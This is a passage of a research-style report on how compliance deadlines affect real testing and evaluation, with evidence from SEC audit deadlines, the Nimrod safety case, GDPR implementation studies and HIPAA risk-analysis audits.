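Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they have no data on how many patients the drugs helped. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried approval could save more people than it kills. Even so, it would make little sense for regulators to be less strict only in December. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals over the year or reviewing some of the rushed ones again.

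### Less time to audit the accounts

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to publish an annual report with accounts checked by an outside auditor. Companies used to have 90 days from the end of their financial year to file it. Starting with the accounts for 2003, the SEC cut this to 75 days for "accelerated filers", broadly companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outside investors. Starting with the accounts for 2006, it cut the limit to 60 days for those with at least $700 million. Companies too small to be accelerated filers still had 90 days.

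Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, used companies' annual reports to study both cuts. They found that the quality of reported earnings, roughly how far investors can rely on a company's announced profits, fell after the rules changed, which they took as a sign of worse audits. Quality fell only where the rules actually shortened the time between the end of the financial year and the auditor's report.

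Suppose one company's auditor normally signed on day 50 and another's on day 88. A 75-day limit doesn't affect the first audit but shortens the second by 13 days. If something else had made accounts less reliable that year, such as a change in the economy, both companies' accounts should have become less reliable. Quality fell only at companies like the second, which suggests that the lost time was the cause. This is the closest any of these fields comes to a direct test of crowding out, because the auditors' duty stayed the same and only some of them lost working days.

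The two companies may differ in other ways, though. When an audit takes 88 days, it is often because the accounts are complicated or badly kept, and other new rules could have hit such a company harder. At about the same time, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act began requiring auditors of these companies to examine internal financial controls as well as the accounts. Auditors therefore had more work to do in fewer days, and both changes may have contributed to the fall in quality.

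The effect was stronger among the smaller accelerated filers, and stronger at the first cut than at the second. Companies and auditors may have learned to work faster after the first cut, but the second applied only to the largest companies, which had bigger finance departments, so the weaker effect may be due more to size than to practice.

Lambert and colleagues also surveyed 32 retired audit partners about the difficulties of working with less time. One was getting and checking complicated valuations, such as those of pensions, derivatives and goodwill (the excess of an acquired business's price over the value of its identifiable assets). These depend on judgement and often on figures from outside specialists, so an auditor can't speed them up simply by working longer hours. Another was settling the corrections that auditors ask companies to make. An auditor who runs out of time may find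 an error but not get it corrected.

A shorter deadline can affect companies it doesn't cover. Dong, Tate and Xu (2020), in *Unexpected Consequences*, studied smaller companies that kept their old deadline. After the rules changed, audits took longer at companies whose auditors had many clients with the new, shorter deadline than at similar companies whose auditors had few. Companies in the first group were also more likely to change auditors, and those that moved to an auditor with fewer such clients then had shorter delays.

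Dong and colleagues measured delays, not audit quality, and can't separate the effect of the shorter deadline from that of the extra work under Section 404. But their results suggest that a regulator who looks only at the companies covered by a deadline may miss some of the harm it causes. Researchers could also underestimate that harm if their comparison group shares auditors with the companies under the deadline, because audits may get worse in both groups. The same could happen under the AI Act, since outside assessors of AI systems are scarce.

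### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Much of the review concerns the aircraft's safety case, a document that is supposed to identify and assess the hazards that could destroy an aircraft and show how to control them. British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

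According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, and H73, the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the impression that it had finished the task properly, and didn't disclose how many hazards remained open. The Ministry's team then rated H73 as tolerable. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its own procedures and apologised.

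Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems rushed its work and cut corners, producing a document that looked complete but lacked much of the analysis. In the summary, however, he gives more weight to causes other than the deadline. Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The Ministry put a fairly junior person in charge without proper supervision. It was also short of money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, records that the Defence Logistics Organisation, which looked after the armed forces' equipment, had a target of cutting its output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06.

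The dates are also evidence that time pressure was not the only cause. In the roughly two years between the handover meetings and the fire, the Ministry could have completed the analysis if anyone had noticed that it was incomplete. A later deadline would have helped only if somebody had used the extra months to close the open hazards, and people who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to do so.

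The Nimrod case is better evidence that documentation can replace evaluation with or without a deadline. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a summary by a safety specialist who met Haddon-Cave during the inquiry, reports that consultancy fees for one version of the safety case were more than £3 million, and that the exercise drew resources away from managing the aircraft's actual safety. The work was largely collecting old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when it should have been a search for ways it was unsafe. In *Zen and safety cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". The review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", which would remind the people writing them to look for risks.

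### From outside reviewers to firms that assess themselves

Drug reviewers and auditors judge other people's products, while most firms under the GDPR, HIPAA and the AI Act assess their own systems. This difference could make a deadline either more or less harmful.

Deadline pressure could be more harmful when a firm tests its own product, because the firm has more to lose from a bad result. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can ask the company for more data or miss the deadline, which is allowed for one in ten applications. A firm that finds a serious fault in its own product a week before the deadline has to delay the launch, pay for repairs and explain the delay to customers. It might prefer to run an easier test or record the fault as minor. The Nimrod safety case is the closest of these examples to self-assessment, since the manufacturer was examining its own aircraft. Even an independent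 adviser failed to catch the missing work in that case.

However, a firm usually has much more freedom than the FDA or an auditor to choose when to start testing. The FDA can't review an application before it arrives, and an auditor can't finish checking a year's accounts before the year is over. A company that must comply in two years can begin testing tomorrow. Lambert and colleagues found harm only where the new rules took working days away, so a distant deadline shouldn't much affect testing at a firm that starts early. Firms that put off the work until the last few months are more like the auditors.

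Another difference is that the FDA and the audit firms had trained staff and established methods long before their deadlines got shorter. A clinic that has never analysed the risks to its patients' records has no such work for a deadline to crowd out, and the deadline may prompt its first analysis. The drug and audit studies are more relevant to firms that already test their systems, especially smaller firms with few spare staff.

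These firms may also find a deadline harder to handle than the FDA or an auditor does, because they have less practice. Auditors face the same date every year and the FDA reviews a steady flow of applications, but the date a law starts to apply comes only once for a given duty. If the SEC's second cut had a weaker effect partly because of learning, the first cut is the better guide to what happens when a new law takes effect.

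Mistakes are also less likely to be discovered. Doctors, patients and drug companies report side effects, and the FDA can then add a warning or have the drug withdrawn, even if this takes years. When hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant usually has no way of knowing. A company that skimped on testing to meet a deadline may never find out what more thorough tests would have caught.

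## What did firms do before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018?

Firms had about two years to prepare for the GDPR, so those that started promptly could have both written their documents and tested their systems. Many left at least the publicly visible changes until the last month.

### Half the updates came in the last month

Degeling and colleagues followed the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, a total of 6,759 sites after removing duplicates. The paper's abstract gives 6,579, apparently an error, since the counts in the body add up to 6,759. They scanned the sites about once a month from January to October 2018 and looked up older privacy policies in the Internet Archive.

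Half of the sites updated their policies in the month before the deadline. More than 60% had changed nothing in 2016 or 2017, although this figure comes from only about 800 archived policies for each year. In June, after the deadline, another 118 sites made their first update since early 2016. Some firms may have finished their drafts long before publishing them, as the German firms that Ganglmair and colleagues studied may have done. But if firms published their policies soon after doing the work, many of them left it to the last few weeks of a two-year transition, and a longer transition might only have delayed the rush.

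Most of the visible changes were to documents and notices. The share of sites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6% in January to 84.5% just after the deadline. The largest rises were in countries where policies had been rare, such as Latvia. The share with cookie notices, which tell visitors that a site stores small files on their devices, rose from 46.1% to 62.1%.

The sites' handling of data changed much less. In January, the average site used 3.5 outside services that an ad blocker would block, and Degeling and colleagues found no significant change by June. Only 37 sites had begun asking for explicit consent before tracking visitors. Many sites had therefore added a tracking notice without giving visitors a real choice.

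Encryption is a partial exception. The share of sites that automatically encrypted their connections with visitors grew from 59.9% in December 2017 to 80.2% in November 2018. Most of this growth continued a longer trend, but the share rose by 3.9 percentage points between early May and June, compared with a monthly average of 1.9. The deadline may therefore have led firms to do a little security work sooner, along with a great deal of drafting.

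In *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) used software to compare English-language privacy policies from before the deadline with the same sites' policies up to a year after it. The 3,084 policies from sites popular in the EU grew by an average of 35% in word count, and covered more of the topics that the GDPR requires, such as how long a site keeps people's data.

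Privacy policies did not consistently become more informative. About 25% became more specific about what data the site collected and shared, but nearly 23% became less specific. On seven tests based on guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, an average of 15.1% of policies improved and 10.3% got worse. Some firms seem to have covered more topics by describing each one more vaguely. The new EU policies looked slightly better to 470 online participants, who rated screenshots of them as attractive 51.1% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the old ones.

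### Websites dropped vendors, then added more

A browser can record part of what a site actually does with data, beyond what its privacy policy describes. When someone opens a news site, the browser usually contacts outside vendors that supply advertising, video or visitor statistics, and often sends them information that identifies the visitor. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) counted these vendors on 27,303 popular sites. The researchers scanned each site as if from France, starting two days before the GDPR deadline and finishing in December 2018.

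The average site had 14.5 vendors before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of 15%. About three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline. The number of advertising vendors fell the most, by 24%.

Cutting vendors was a real change in practice, because fewer companies received visitors' data. It could also be expensive, since earlier research that Johnson and colleagues cite found that advertising prices fall by about half when advertisers can't use cookies to recognise visitors. A firm that wanted only to appear compliant could have rewritten its privacy policy and kept its vendors.

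The cuts were deepest at sites with some European visitors but not many, which dropped about twice as many vendors as sites with a mostly European audience. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine for a large company is 4% of its worldwide revenue. A company with revenue of €1 billion, of which €50 million comes from Europe, risks a fine of €40 million, or 80% of its European revenue. For a company that earns the whole billion in Europe, the same fine is only 4% of its European revenue. But the first company also gives up less income by dropping vendors for its European visitors, so it might have made deeper cuts even if the maximum fine had been smaller.

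The 15% fall is hard to reconcile with Degeling and colleagues' finding that tracking hardly changed. They may have found little change partly because they compared January with June. Vendor use had been growing before the deadline and was recovering by June, so that comparison would understate the fall. However, they found no drop in outside companies' cookies between May and June, while Johnson and colleagues found that vendors using such cookies declined much like the others. For the days around the deadline, the 15% figure is more convincing because it comes from a larger sample and closely spaced scans.

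After May, sites added vendors, although they had just shown that they could operate with fewer, and by the end of 2018 the average number was back to its earlier level. If lack of time had been the main obstacle to compliance, sites would probably have kept cutting vendors as they caught up on unfinished work.

Weak enforcement is a more plausible explanation, because websites had little reason to fear a penalty for adding vendors again. Regulators criticised the industry repeatedly but fined nobody in it until December 2020, when the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. Irish and Dutch regulators noted that many sites still contacted vendors before visitors had consented in 2019, which broke the rules. In a 2020 survey by the EU's central privacy regulator, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the resources they needed.

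Two other findings fit this explanation. At the end of the year, use of advertising vendors, which regulators had scrutinised most, was still 6% below its earlier level. Vendor use fell again around the 2020 revision of the advertising industry's consent rules and a 2021 French deadline on cookies, both of which made penalties seem more likely.

Johnson and colleagues offer the enforcement explanation only as speculation, and they had no group of unaffected websites for comparison. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR, and they calculate that continued growth could explain about a fifth of the recovery. Sites restored only a third of the connections they had cut in the first week. Most of the recovery came from vendors a site had not been using before the deadline, so some sites may have been buying new services rather than reversing their earlier cuts.

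The first cuts may also have been a precaution. In May 2018, firms didn't know how regulators would read the law or what competitors would do. Some may have dropped vendors, then started adding them again once they saw that other sites had kept theirs. If so, clearer guidance before the deadline might have produced smaller cuts that lasted.

None of this shows whether firms tested anything. A publisher might drop an advertising company after tracing where its visitors' data goes, or because a lawyer asked for a shorter list of vendors, and a scan of the website would look the same in both cases. Much of the research has this limit, because researchers can scan thousands of websites without permission but need a company's cooperation to see its internal tests. *SoK* (Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 270 computer science papers on internet privacy laws, most of them about the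 GDPR. Of these, 160 measured how organisations had implemented the laws, but only about 33 of the 160 tracked changes over time.

### Impact assessments

The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The assessment is meant to find the risks while the organisation can still change the design. Organisations rarely publish their assessments in full, so most evidence about their quality comes from the people who write and review them.

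Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026), in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewed 26 of these people, from 17 countries, in early 2025. Several recalled having little guidance and few established methods just after the GDPR took effect. One said that "everybody was just learning from one another". Some borrowed the French regulator's method or built their own from it. A few had done similar assessments before the law required them, but without a standard method.

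Many organisations therefore had the duty before they knew how to carry it out. Extra months would probably have helped only if regulators had used them to publish methods and train people.

Many of the problems remained seven years later. Five interviewees said organisations mostly carry out assessments as an afterthought, and one of them noted that a design is harder to change by then. About half of the 24 who discussed thoroughness had used or seen a lightweight approach, which some compared to ticking boxes. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit standard for deciding whether an assessment was good enough. Others checked whether it answered every question, or whether it identified the risks and ways to reduce them.

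A privacy engineer in the United States said it is very hard to know whether the answers in an assessment are accurate without testing them. The engineer preferred threat modelling, working out how a system could expose or misuse people's data, because ordinary assessments often missed the real problem. The remark fits Waldman's account of privacy professionals who treat a completed form as protection, although this engineer objected to the practice.

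Some of the time pressure came from companies' own schedules. At one company, staff who couldn't reduce a high risk within the required time passed it to senior managers, who could formally accept it. Another let projects go ahead while engineers were still working on the safeguards, and recorded the remaining risk. Both companies could therefore document a fault instead of fixing it on time. But two interviewees said they would stop a project if the risks were too high, so an assessment can sometimes prevent a harmful design from going ahead.

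Wairimu and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks and referrals, and the sample is too small to show how common these practices are. Participants' memories of 2018 may also have faded by 2025. But a deadline that passed seven years earlier can't directly explain why people now start their assessments too late. The lack of agreed methods and quality checks, along with pressure to launch products, seems a better explanation.

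### Security spending and breaches

DCMS's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2018* (2018), from the UK government department then responsible for digital policy, found that only 38% of British businesses had heard of the GDPR as the deadline approached. The deadline could not yet have taken time away from testing at the rest. Just over a quarter of the businesses that had heard of the GDPR had changed anything because of it, and just under half of that group, or about 5% of all businesses, had changed their cyber security.

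By late 2018, 30% of businesses and 36% of charities had changed their cyber security because of the GDPR. The polling company Ipsos (2019) reported that 60% of these organisations had written new policies, but only 4% to 11% had changed their firewalls or system settings, which is at most about 4% of all the organisations surveyed. Some of those that didn't change their firewalls may already have had good ones, and a policy can lead to better practice.

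Many large companies also had plans for responding to a cyber attack that they didn't test regularly. In a survey of the FTSE 350, an index of large firms listed in London, about 95% of companies had such a plan, but only 57% of those tested it regularly, according to Out-Law News, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Without earlier figures, it isn't possible to tell whether the GDPR widened or narrowed this gap. The same survey found that boards at 77% of businesses had given cyber risk more attention since the GDPR was introduced, and 55% of those businesses had strengthened their security measures as a result.

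Hiring data provide stronger evidence of substantive work. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, studied British job advertisements from 2013 to 2020. They ranked industries by how many firms the UK regulator had taken action against, and compared the top quarter with the rest. In the top quarter, the share of advertisements asking for cyber security skills rose by an extra 26% in 2016–2018 and an extra 52% in 2019–2020. Only about one advertisement in a hundred asked for these skills to begin with.

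The gap was already statistically significant in 2017, the year before the deadline, so some firms started preparing early. But the GDPR may not have been the only reason. A 2015 reform had let the regulator fine firms under the rules on electronic communications without proving substantial damage or distress. An advertisement also doesn't guarantee a hire, and some security jobs consist largely of managing policies.

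Firms with more cash in 2015 increased their demand for security staff more than firms with less cash did, while firms that made little use of data showed no significant change in demand. If firms with little cash wanted to hire but couldn't afford to, a longer transition might have helped them spread the cost, but it would have done little for firms that saw no reason to hire.

Security hiring kept growing after the deadline, while the cuts in website vendors were soon offset. Both followed from the same law and deadline, but the penalties were more credible for security. Koutroumpis and colleagues note that the largest data protection fines have often followed data breaches. This is only a loose comparison, because the firms and the kinds of work differ. The threat of a large fine may also have mattered more than how often the regulator imposed one. In 2018, the maximum fine in the UK rose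 from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the regulator began to rely more on advice and requests for one-off corrections.

It is less clear whether the extra spending prevented breaches. The share of British businesses that reported a breach or attack in the past year fell from 43% to 32% in the survey after the GDPR took effect, and the government partly credited the new law in DCMS's *Businesses and charities urged to take action to prevent cyber attacks* (2019). Ian Birdsey, a cyber risk specialist at Pinsent Masons, told Out-Law News that the fall was surprising because the firm had seen a surge in incidents over the same period. The survey counts only attacks that businesses notice and are willing to disclose, and bigger fines could make them less willing.

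*Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) makes a better comparison, between American firms that were subject to the GDPR and American firms that were not. The University of East Anglia reports that firms subject to the GDPR became less likely to disclose a breach after it took effect, mainly because of fewer cases of hacking and malware. The researchers suggest that greater investment in security may be the reason. The French data protection regulator, CNIL (2025), estimated that the GDPR's requirement to tell people when a breach has exposed their data had saved between €585 million and €1.4 billion across the EU by reducing identity theft. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in showing that the law works, and its estimate doesn't measure how much testing firms did.

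Outside researchers have directly tested how organisations check the identity of people who use their GDPR right to see their own data. The researchers tried to obtain other people's data by impersonating them with publicly available information. Birrell and colleagues summarise three such experiments, which succeeded with 10 of 14 organisations, 15 of 55 and 60 of 150. An organisation could have found this weakness by running the same test on itself. A follow-up years later, long after any rush to meet the deadline, found that about half of the vulnerable organisations were still open to the same attack.

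## Did HIPAA's deadlines produce real security risk analysis?

Since April 2005, HIPAA's Security Rule has required most health organisations to analyse the risks to their electronic health data. Outsiders rarely see such analyses, but in 2016 and 2017 federal auditors asked a random sample of health organisations and their contractors for theirs. Only about one in seven had an adequate one. The audits took place more than a decade after the deadline, so a lack of time to prepare for it can't explain most of these failures.

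### What a risk analysis involves

The Security Rule requires an accurate and thorough assessment of the risk that the wrong person will read patient data, that someone will alter it, or that it will be missing when a doctor needs it.

A hypothetical clinic with three doctors first has to find all the patient data it creates, receives, stores or sends. Most of this is in the medical records system, but some may be in a spreadsheet of appointments, on a laptop a doctor takes home, or in a backup a contractor keeps. For each of these places, the clinic lists the threats and the weaknesses that would let them do harm. For the laptop, the threat could be theft and the weakness an unencrypted disk. The clinic then estimates how likely each event is and how much damage it would do, and combines the two into a risk rating. Theft of the laptop might be a high risk, while a flood in the server room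 might be a low one because the backup is elsewhere. The clinic writes all this down and revises it after a security incident or a change such as a new records system.

A separate duty, risk management, requires the clinic to act on the results by encrypting the laptop or otherwise reducing the risk to a reasonable level. A clinic that rates the laptop as a high risk and leaves it unencrypted has evaluated the risk without reducing it.

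An inspector can't easily verify either duty. The rule's drafters wanted it to stay useful as technology changed, so they didn't prescribe particular technologies, and what counts as reasonable depends on the clinic. An analysis that omits the doctor's laptop may look complete to anyone who doesn't know the laptop exists.

### What the auditors found

HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces HIPAA. Congress told the department in 2009 to audit organisations periodically, and the office ran a pilot with site visits in 2012. For the second round, in 2016 and 2017, it tried cheaper desk audits based entirely on documents. HHS's report on that round covers 166 health organisations, mostly doctors' practices, pharmacies and hospitals, and 41 of their business associates. Each had ten business days to upload what the auditors asked for.

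The auditors randomly assigned 103 of the health organisations to an audit of their privacy and breach-notification duties, and the other 63 to an audit of risk analysis and risk management. They rated compliance with each duty from 1 to 5, where 1 meant full compliance, 2 meant substantial compliance, and 5 meant no evidence of a serious attempt. The table counts every audited organisation, including a few to which a duty didn't apply, such as those without a website.

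| Duty | Number audited | Rated 1 | Rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting the privacy notice on the website | 103 | 59 | 75 (73%) |
| Telling patients about a breach on time | 103 | 67 | 73 (71%) |
| Content of the privacy notice | 103 | 2 | 36 (35%) |
| Content of breach notices | 103 | 14 | 29 (28%) |
| Giving patients access to their records | 103 | 1 | 11 (11%) |
| Risk analysis, health organisations | 63 | 0 | 9 (14%) |
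| Risk management, health organisations | 63 | 2 | 4 (6%) |
| Risk analysis, business associates | 41 | 3 | 7 (17%) |
| Risk management, business associates | 41 | 0 | 5 (12%) |

Some organisations seem not to have known what a risk analysis was. When the auditors asked for one, they received a description of a patient's prescription coverage, a document about pharmacy fraud, and a page on which employees had signed a code of conduct. Others sent a template manual with no sign that anyone had adapted or used it. Health-care providers often sent records of a security contractor's work but no analysis showing why the work was needed.

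Organisations that had identified their risks didn't always reduce them. Some planned to encrypt their data but never did, or took unreasonably long to do so. One had an appropriate risk management plan in 2013 but hadn't updated it since.

Desk audits can make an organisation look worse than it is. A hospital may have tested its systems but kept poor records, or failed to find the records within ten days. Of the 56 organisations that responded to their draft results on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood either the law or the auditors' request. The audits could also make an organisation look better than it was, since nobody visited to check that a well-written analysis described the real systems. Still, bad record-keeping alone does not easily explain the template manuals and irrelevant documents.

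### Did the paperwork displace the analysis?

Organisations did best on the duties that other people can most easily check. Anyone can look for a privacy notice on a hospital's website, and patients can read the date on a breach notification letter. This pattern is consistent with organisations focusing their effort where others would notice a failure.

The content of the privacy notice fits this pattern less well. The notice is public, officials can check it against a list, and HHS publishes a model that organisations can fill in. Yet only two of the 103 notices fully met the requirements, which counts against crowding out. Many organisations apparently did the visible minimum by posting some notice on their websites.

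No health organisation went through both kinds of audit, because each was randomly assigned to one. The results therefore can't show whether the organisations with the best notices had the worst risk analyses, as crowding out would predict, or whether the same badly run organisations failed at both.

These results do make it unlikely that the deadline merely postponed the work. If organisations had rushed their documents in 2005 and planned to analyse their risks later, most should have had an analysis by 2016. Business associates, such as billing companies and insurance agencies, did about equally badly, though Congress made them directly subject to the Security Rule only in its 2009 law, years after the deadline for health organisations. The comparison is rough because these businesses differ from clinics in many ways, but it doesn't suggest that the later date led to better analysis.

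A lack of skill probably explains part of the failure. Many organisations paid outside companies to do the analysis, but HHS found that these companies often failed to meet the requirements too. Some organisations believed buying a security product satisfied the whole rule. More time before the deadline wouldn't have helped a clinic that hired an incompetent assessor or misunderstood the rule.

Enforcement was also weak for a long time. The audit pilot came seven years after the Security Rule's main deadline, and an organisation was unlikely to be selected in the second round.

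Some organisations improved without a new deadline. One small provider sent the auditors an inadequate analysis from 2010, a much better one from 2013 and a comprehensive one from 2015. HHS doesn't explain why the provider improved, and one example proves little about others, but it does show that a small organisation could learn to do the analysis well.

### Paying hospitals to declare that they did it

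Federal payments may have prompted some of the risk analyses that the auditors saw. Under a programme to spread electronic health records, hospitals could earn money by formally declaring that they put such records to "meaningful use", and one of the conditions was a security risk analysis. According to HHS, organisations with partial evidence of risk management often sent the auditors the documents they had prepared for this programme. Those documents covered only the data in certified record systems and left out other patient data, such as the appointment spreadsheet in the clinic example, so they met the programme's requirement but not the Security Rule's.

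Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, examined whether hospitals that attested went on to have fewer data breaches. They matched these hospitals with similar ones and compared how breaches changed in the two groups, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation was not linked to deliberate breaches by staff.

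The early rise in accidents may have come from employees getting used to new systems, or from hospitals noticing more of their mistakes. The one-off gain against outsiders is consistent with hospitals doing a round of security work to qualify for the money and then stopping. It still suggests that a hospital's declaration about itself can bring some real protection. Hospitals also received money and new record systems, so the study doesn't show that the risk analysis alone caused the improvement.

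### Spending before a breach or after one

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, distinguished proactive security spending, which a hospital makes because it expects trouble, from reactive spending, which it makes because it has just had trouble. The sample was 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* The researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate at which hospitals suffer breaches.

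Proactive investment was associated with fewer breaches and was more cost-effective than reactive investment. However, it helped less when external pressure prompted it than when hospitals made it voluntarily. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary of the paper, suggests this may be because hospitals facing a mandate concentrate on satisfying it instead of analysing their own threats. If so, the requirement itself displaced some of that analysis, regardless of its deadline.

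In an appendix analysis that measures investment in money, Kwon and Johnson estimate that each unit of proactive investment lowered the breach rate by 4% where no additional legal requirement applied, but by only about 1% where one did. Reactive investment had no detectable effect in either case. HIPAA covered all the hospitals, so the comparison isn't between hospitals with and without HIPAA.

These figures are weaker evidence against legal requirements than they seem. The estimated loss of effectiveness is less than twice its standard error, so it could fairly easily be due to chance. In the same calculation, hospitals with no measured security investment had an estimated breach rate about 79% lower where the legal requirement applied. A law might therefore prevent many breaches at hospitals that would otherwise do little, while making each further purchase less useful. Hospitals under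 the requirement may also have differed in other ways, and a hospital that invests before anything goes wrong is probably better managed in general.

### Security products that don't improve security

A hospital can also buy security technology without making it work, for example by installing software that watches for intruders and never assigning anyone to read the alerts. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues tried to separate hospitals that adopt technology symbolically from those that build it into their daily work. They combined data on more than 5,000 American hospitals with public records of 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They counted how many of up to ten kinds of security technology each hospital had, including encryption, firewalls and fingerprint scanners.

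No database records whether a hospital uses its technology properly, so the researchers had to infer it. They used a growth mixture model, which assumes that hospitals belong to hidden groups whose breach risk changes differently over time. They chose two groups based on their theory, and a comparison with one-group and three-group models supported the choice. They then used each hospital's history of breaches to estimate the probability that it belonged to each group. The risk of a breach climbed steeply in one group, while in the other it rose between 2005 and 2006 and then stayed roughly flat.

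The researchers then found that hospitals with climbing risk tended to be older, smaller, and for-profit or religious, to belong to smaller hospital chains, and to have fewer innovative technologies. They called this group symbolic adopters because theories of organisational behaviour had led them to expect these traits in such hospitals. They had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but the data suggested the opposite.

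In the symbolic group, the odds of a breach grew about 6% faster each year for each additional security technology a hospital had. In the other group, the figure was about 2% and not statistically significant. Angst and colleagues conclude that security technology does little good unless hospitals integrate it into their routines.

That conclusion is plausible, but the method partly assumes it. The model put hospitals in the symbolic group because their breaches rose over time, so the group would be expected to have more breaches later. Nobody observed whether these hospitals neglected their technology. Small, old hospitals might have had more breaches because they had less money or outdated computers, even if their staff used every security product as intended. Some of the estimates are also very imprecise. Being for-profit multiplied the odds of belonging to the symbolic group by about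 83, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to more than 1,000.

The symbolic group must also have been small. By the model's estimates, hospitals in this group were about 38 percentage points more likely than other hospitals to have a breach in 2013, yet only 121 of all 5,882 hospitals (2%) had one that year. If the estimates fit the data, the group can't have included much more than one hospital in twenty. In the federal audits, 86% of health organisations had inadequate risk analysis, so most of those organisations can't have been symbolic adopters in the study's sense. Many of them may have avoided a breach by luck.

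Another result suggests that breaches are a poor measure of security. Across all the hospitals, each extra technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach at the start of the period. The researchers suggest that well-equipped hospitals may attract hackers, either as a challenge or because they seem to have more worth stealing. Hospitals with better monitoring may also discover more of their breaches, and the data include only breaches that became public. The count also depends on how researchers treat a breach at a hospital chain. Angst and colleagues counted it as a breach at every hospital in the chain, and found 515 affected hospitals between 2005 and 2010. Kwon and Johnson, who didn't, found 234.

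### More enforcement and a delayed rule

In October 2024, the Office for Civil Rights began an enforcement initiative aimed at organisations without a proper risk analysis. The initiative makes penalties more likely without changing the compliance deadline. If a future round of audits finds much better risk analyses, that would suggest weak enforcement contributed more to the earlier problem than lack of time did.

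The office's cases often start only after something has gone wrong. In June 2026, HHS announced a settlement with the employee benefit plans of Spencer Gifts, a retailer, after a ransomware investigation (HHS, 2026). An organisation that has never been attacked may still expect that nobody will ask for its risk analysis.

HHS's proposed revision of the Security Rule would require organisations to scan their systems for known vulnerabilities at least every six months and to have a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, at least once a year. These requirements would create recurring deadlines rather than a single one. An inspector could tell fairly easily whether a test had taken place, but judging whether it was demanding would still take skill.

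The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The HIPAA Journal reports that HHS estimated the cost to the industry at $33 billion over five years, with $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. It warns that many providers would have to take the money from patient care, and that small and rural ones would suffer most.

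HHS had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) that the department has delayed it to July 2027 and moved it from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions". Another firm, Clark Hill, notes in *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) that the new date is only a planning estimate. A third, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), thinks a substantially revised rule is the most likely outcome and abandonment is unlikely.

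Until then the existing rule applies, so organisations must still do a risk analysis but have no fixed timetable for scans or penetration tests. Some may be putting off tests until they know what the final rule will require. Others may already run them and be unaffected by the delay.

The delay would be more useful if HHS spent it on clearer standards. The EHR Association, which represents software makers with an interest in knowing exactly what to build, complains that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords to follow current authoritative recommendations, without saying whose. The association wants HHS to name the guidance from its own health-care cybersecurity programme, but the main publications there date from 2023. If the department neither names nor updates a standard before July 2027, organisations will have to guess what complies,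 as they would have in 2026.

The revised Privacy Rule, which Hughes reports will get patients their health records faster, has a firm date. From 19 July 2027, organisations will have 15 calendar days to answer a request instead of 30, according to HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test*, a post by a directory of compliance vendors. The post argues that most privacy officials plan to prepare by revising notices, policies and contracts, when the main difficulty is passing a request between departments, record systems and outside vendors in time. It offers no survey to support this, but the audits give some reason for concern. Only 11 of 103 organisations did well on patients' access to their records, and many wrongly believed they had 60 days to respond. A hospital could measure its response time well before the deadline by having an employee request their own records.

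## What happens to effort when a regulator says it will not yet enforce?

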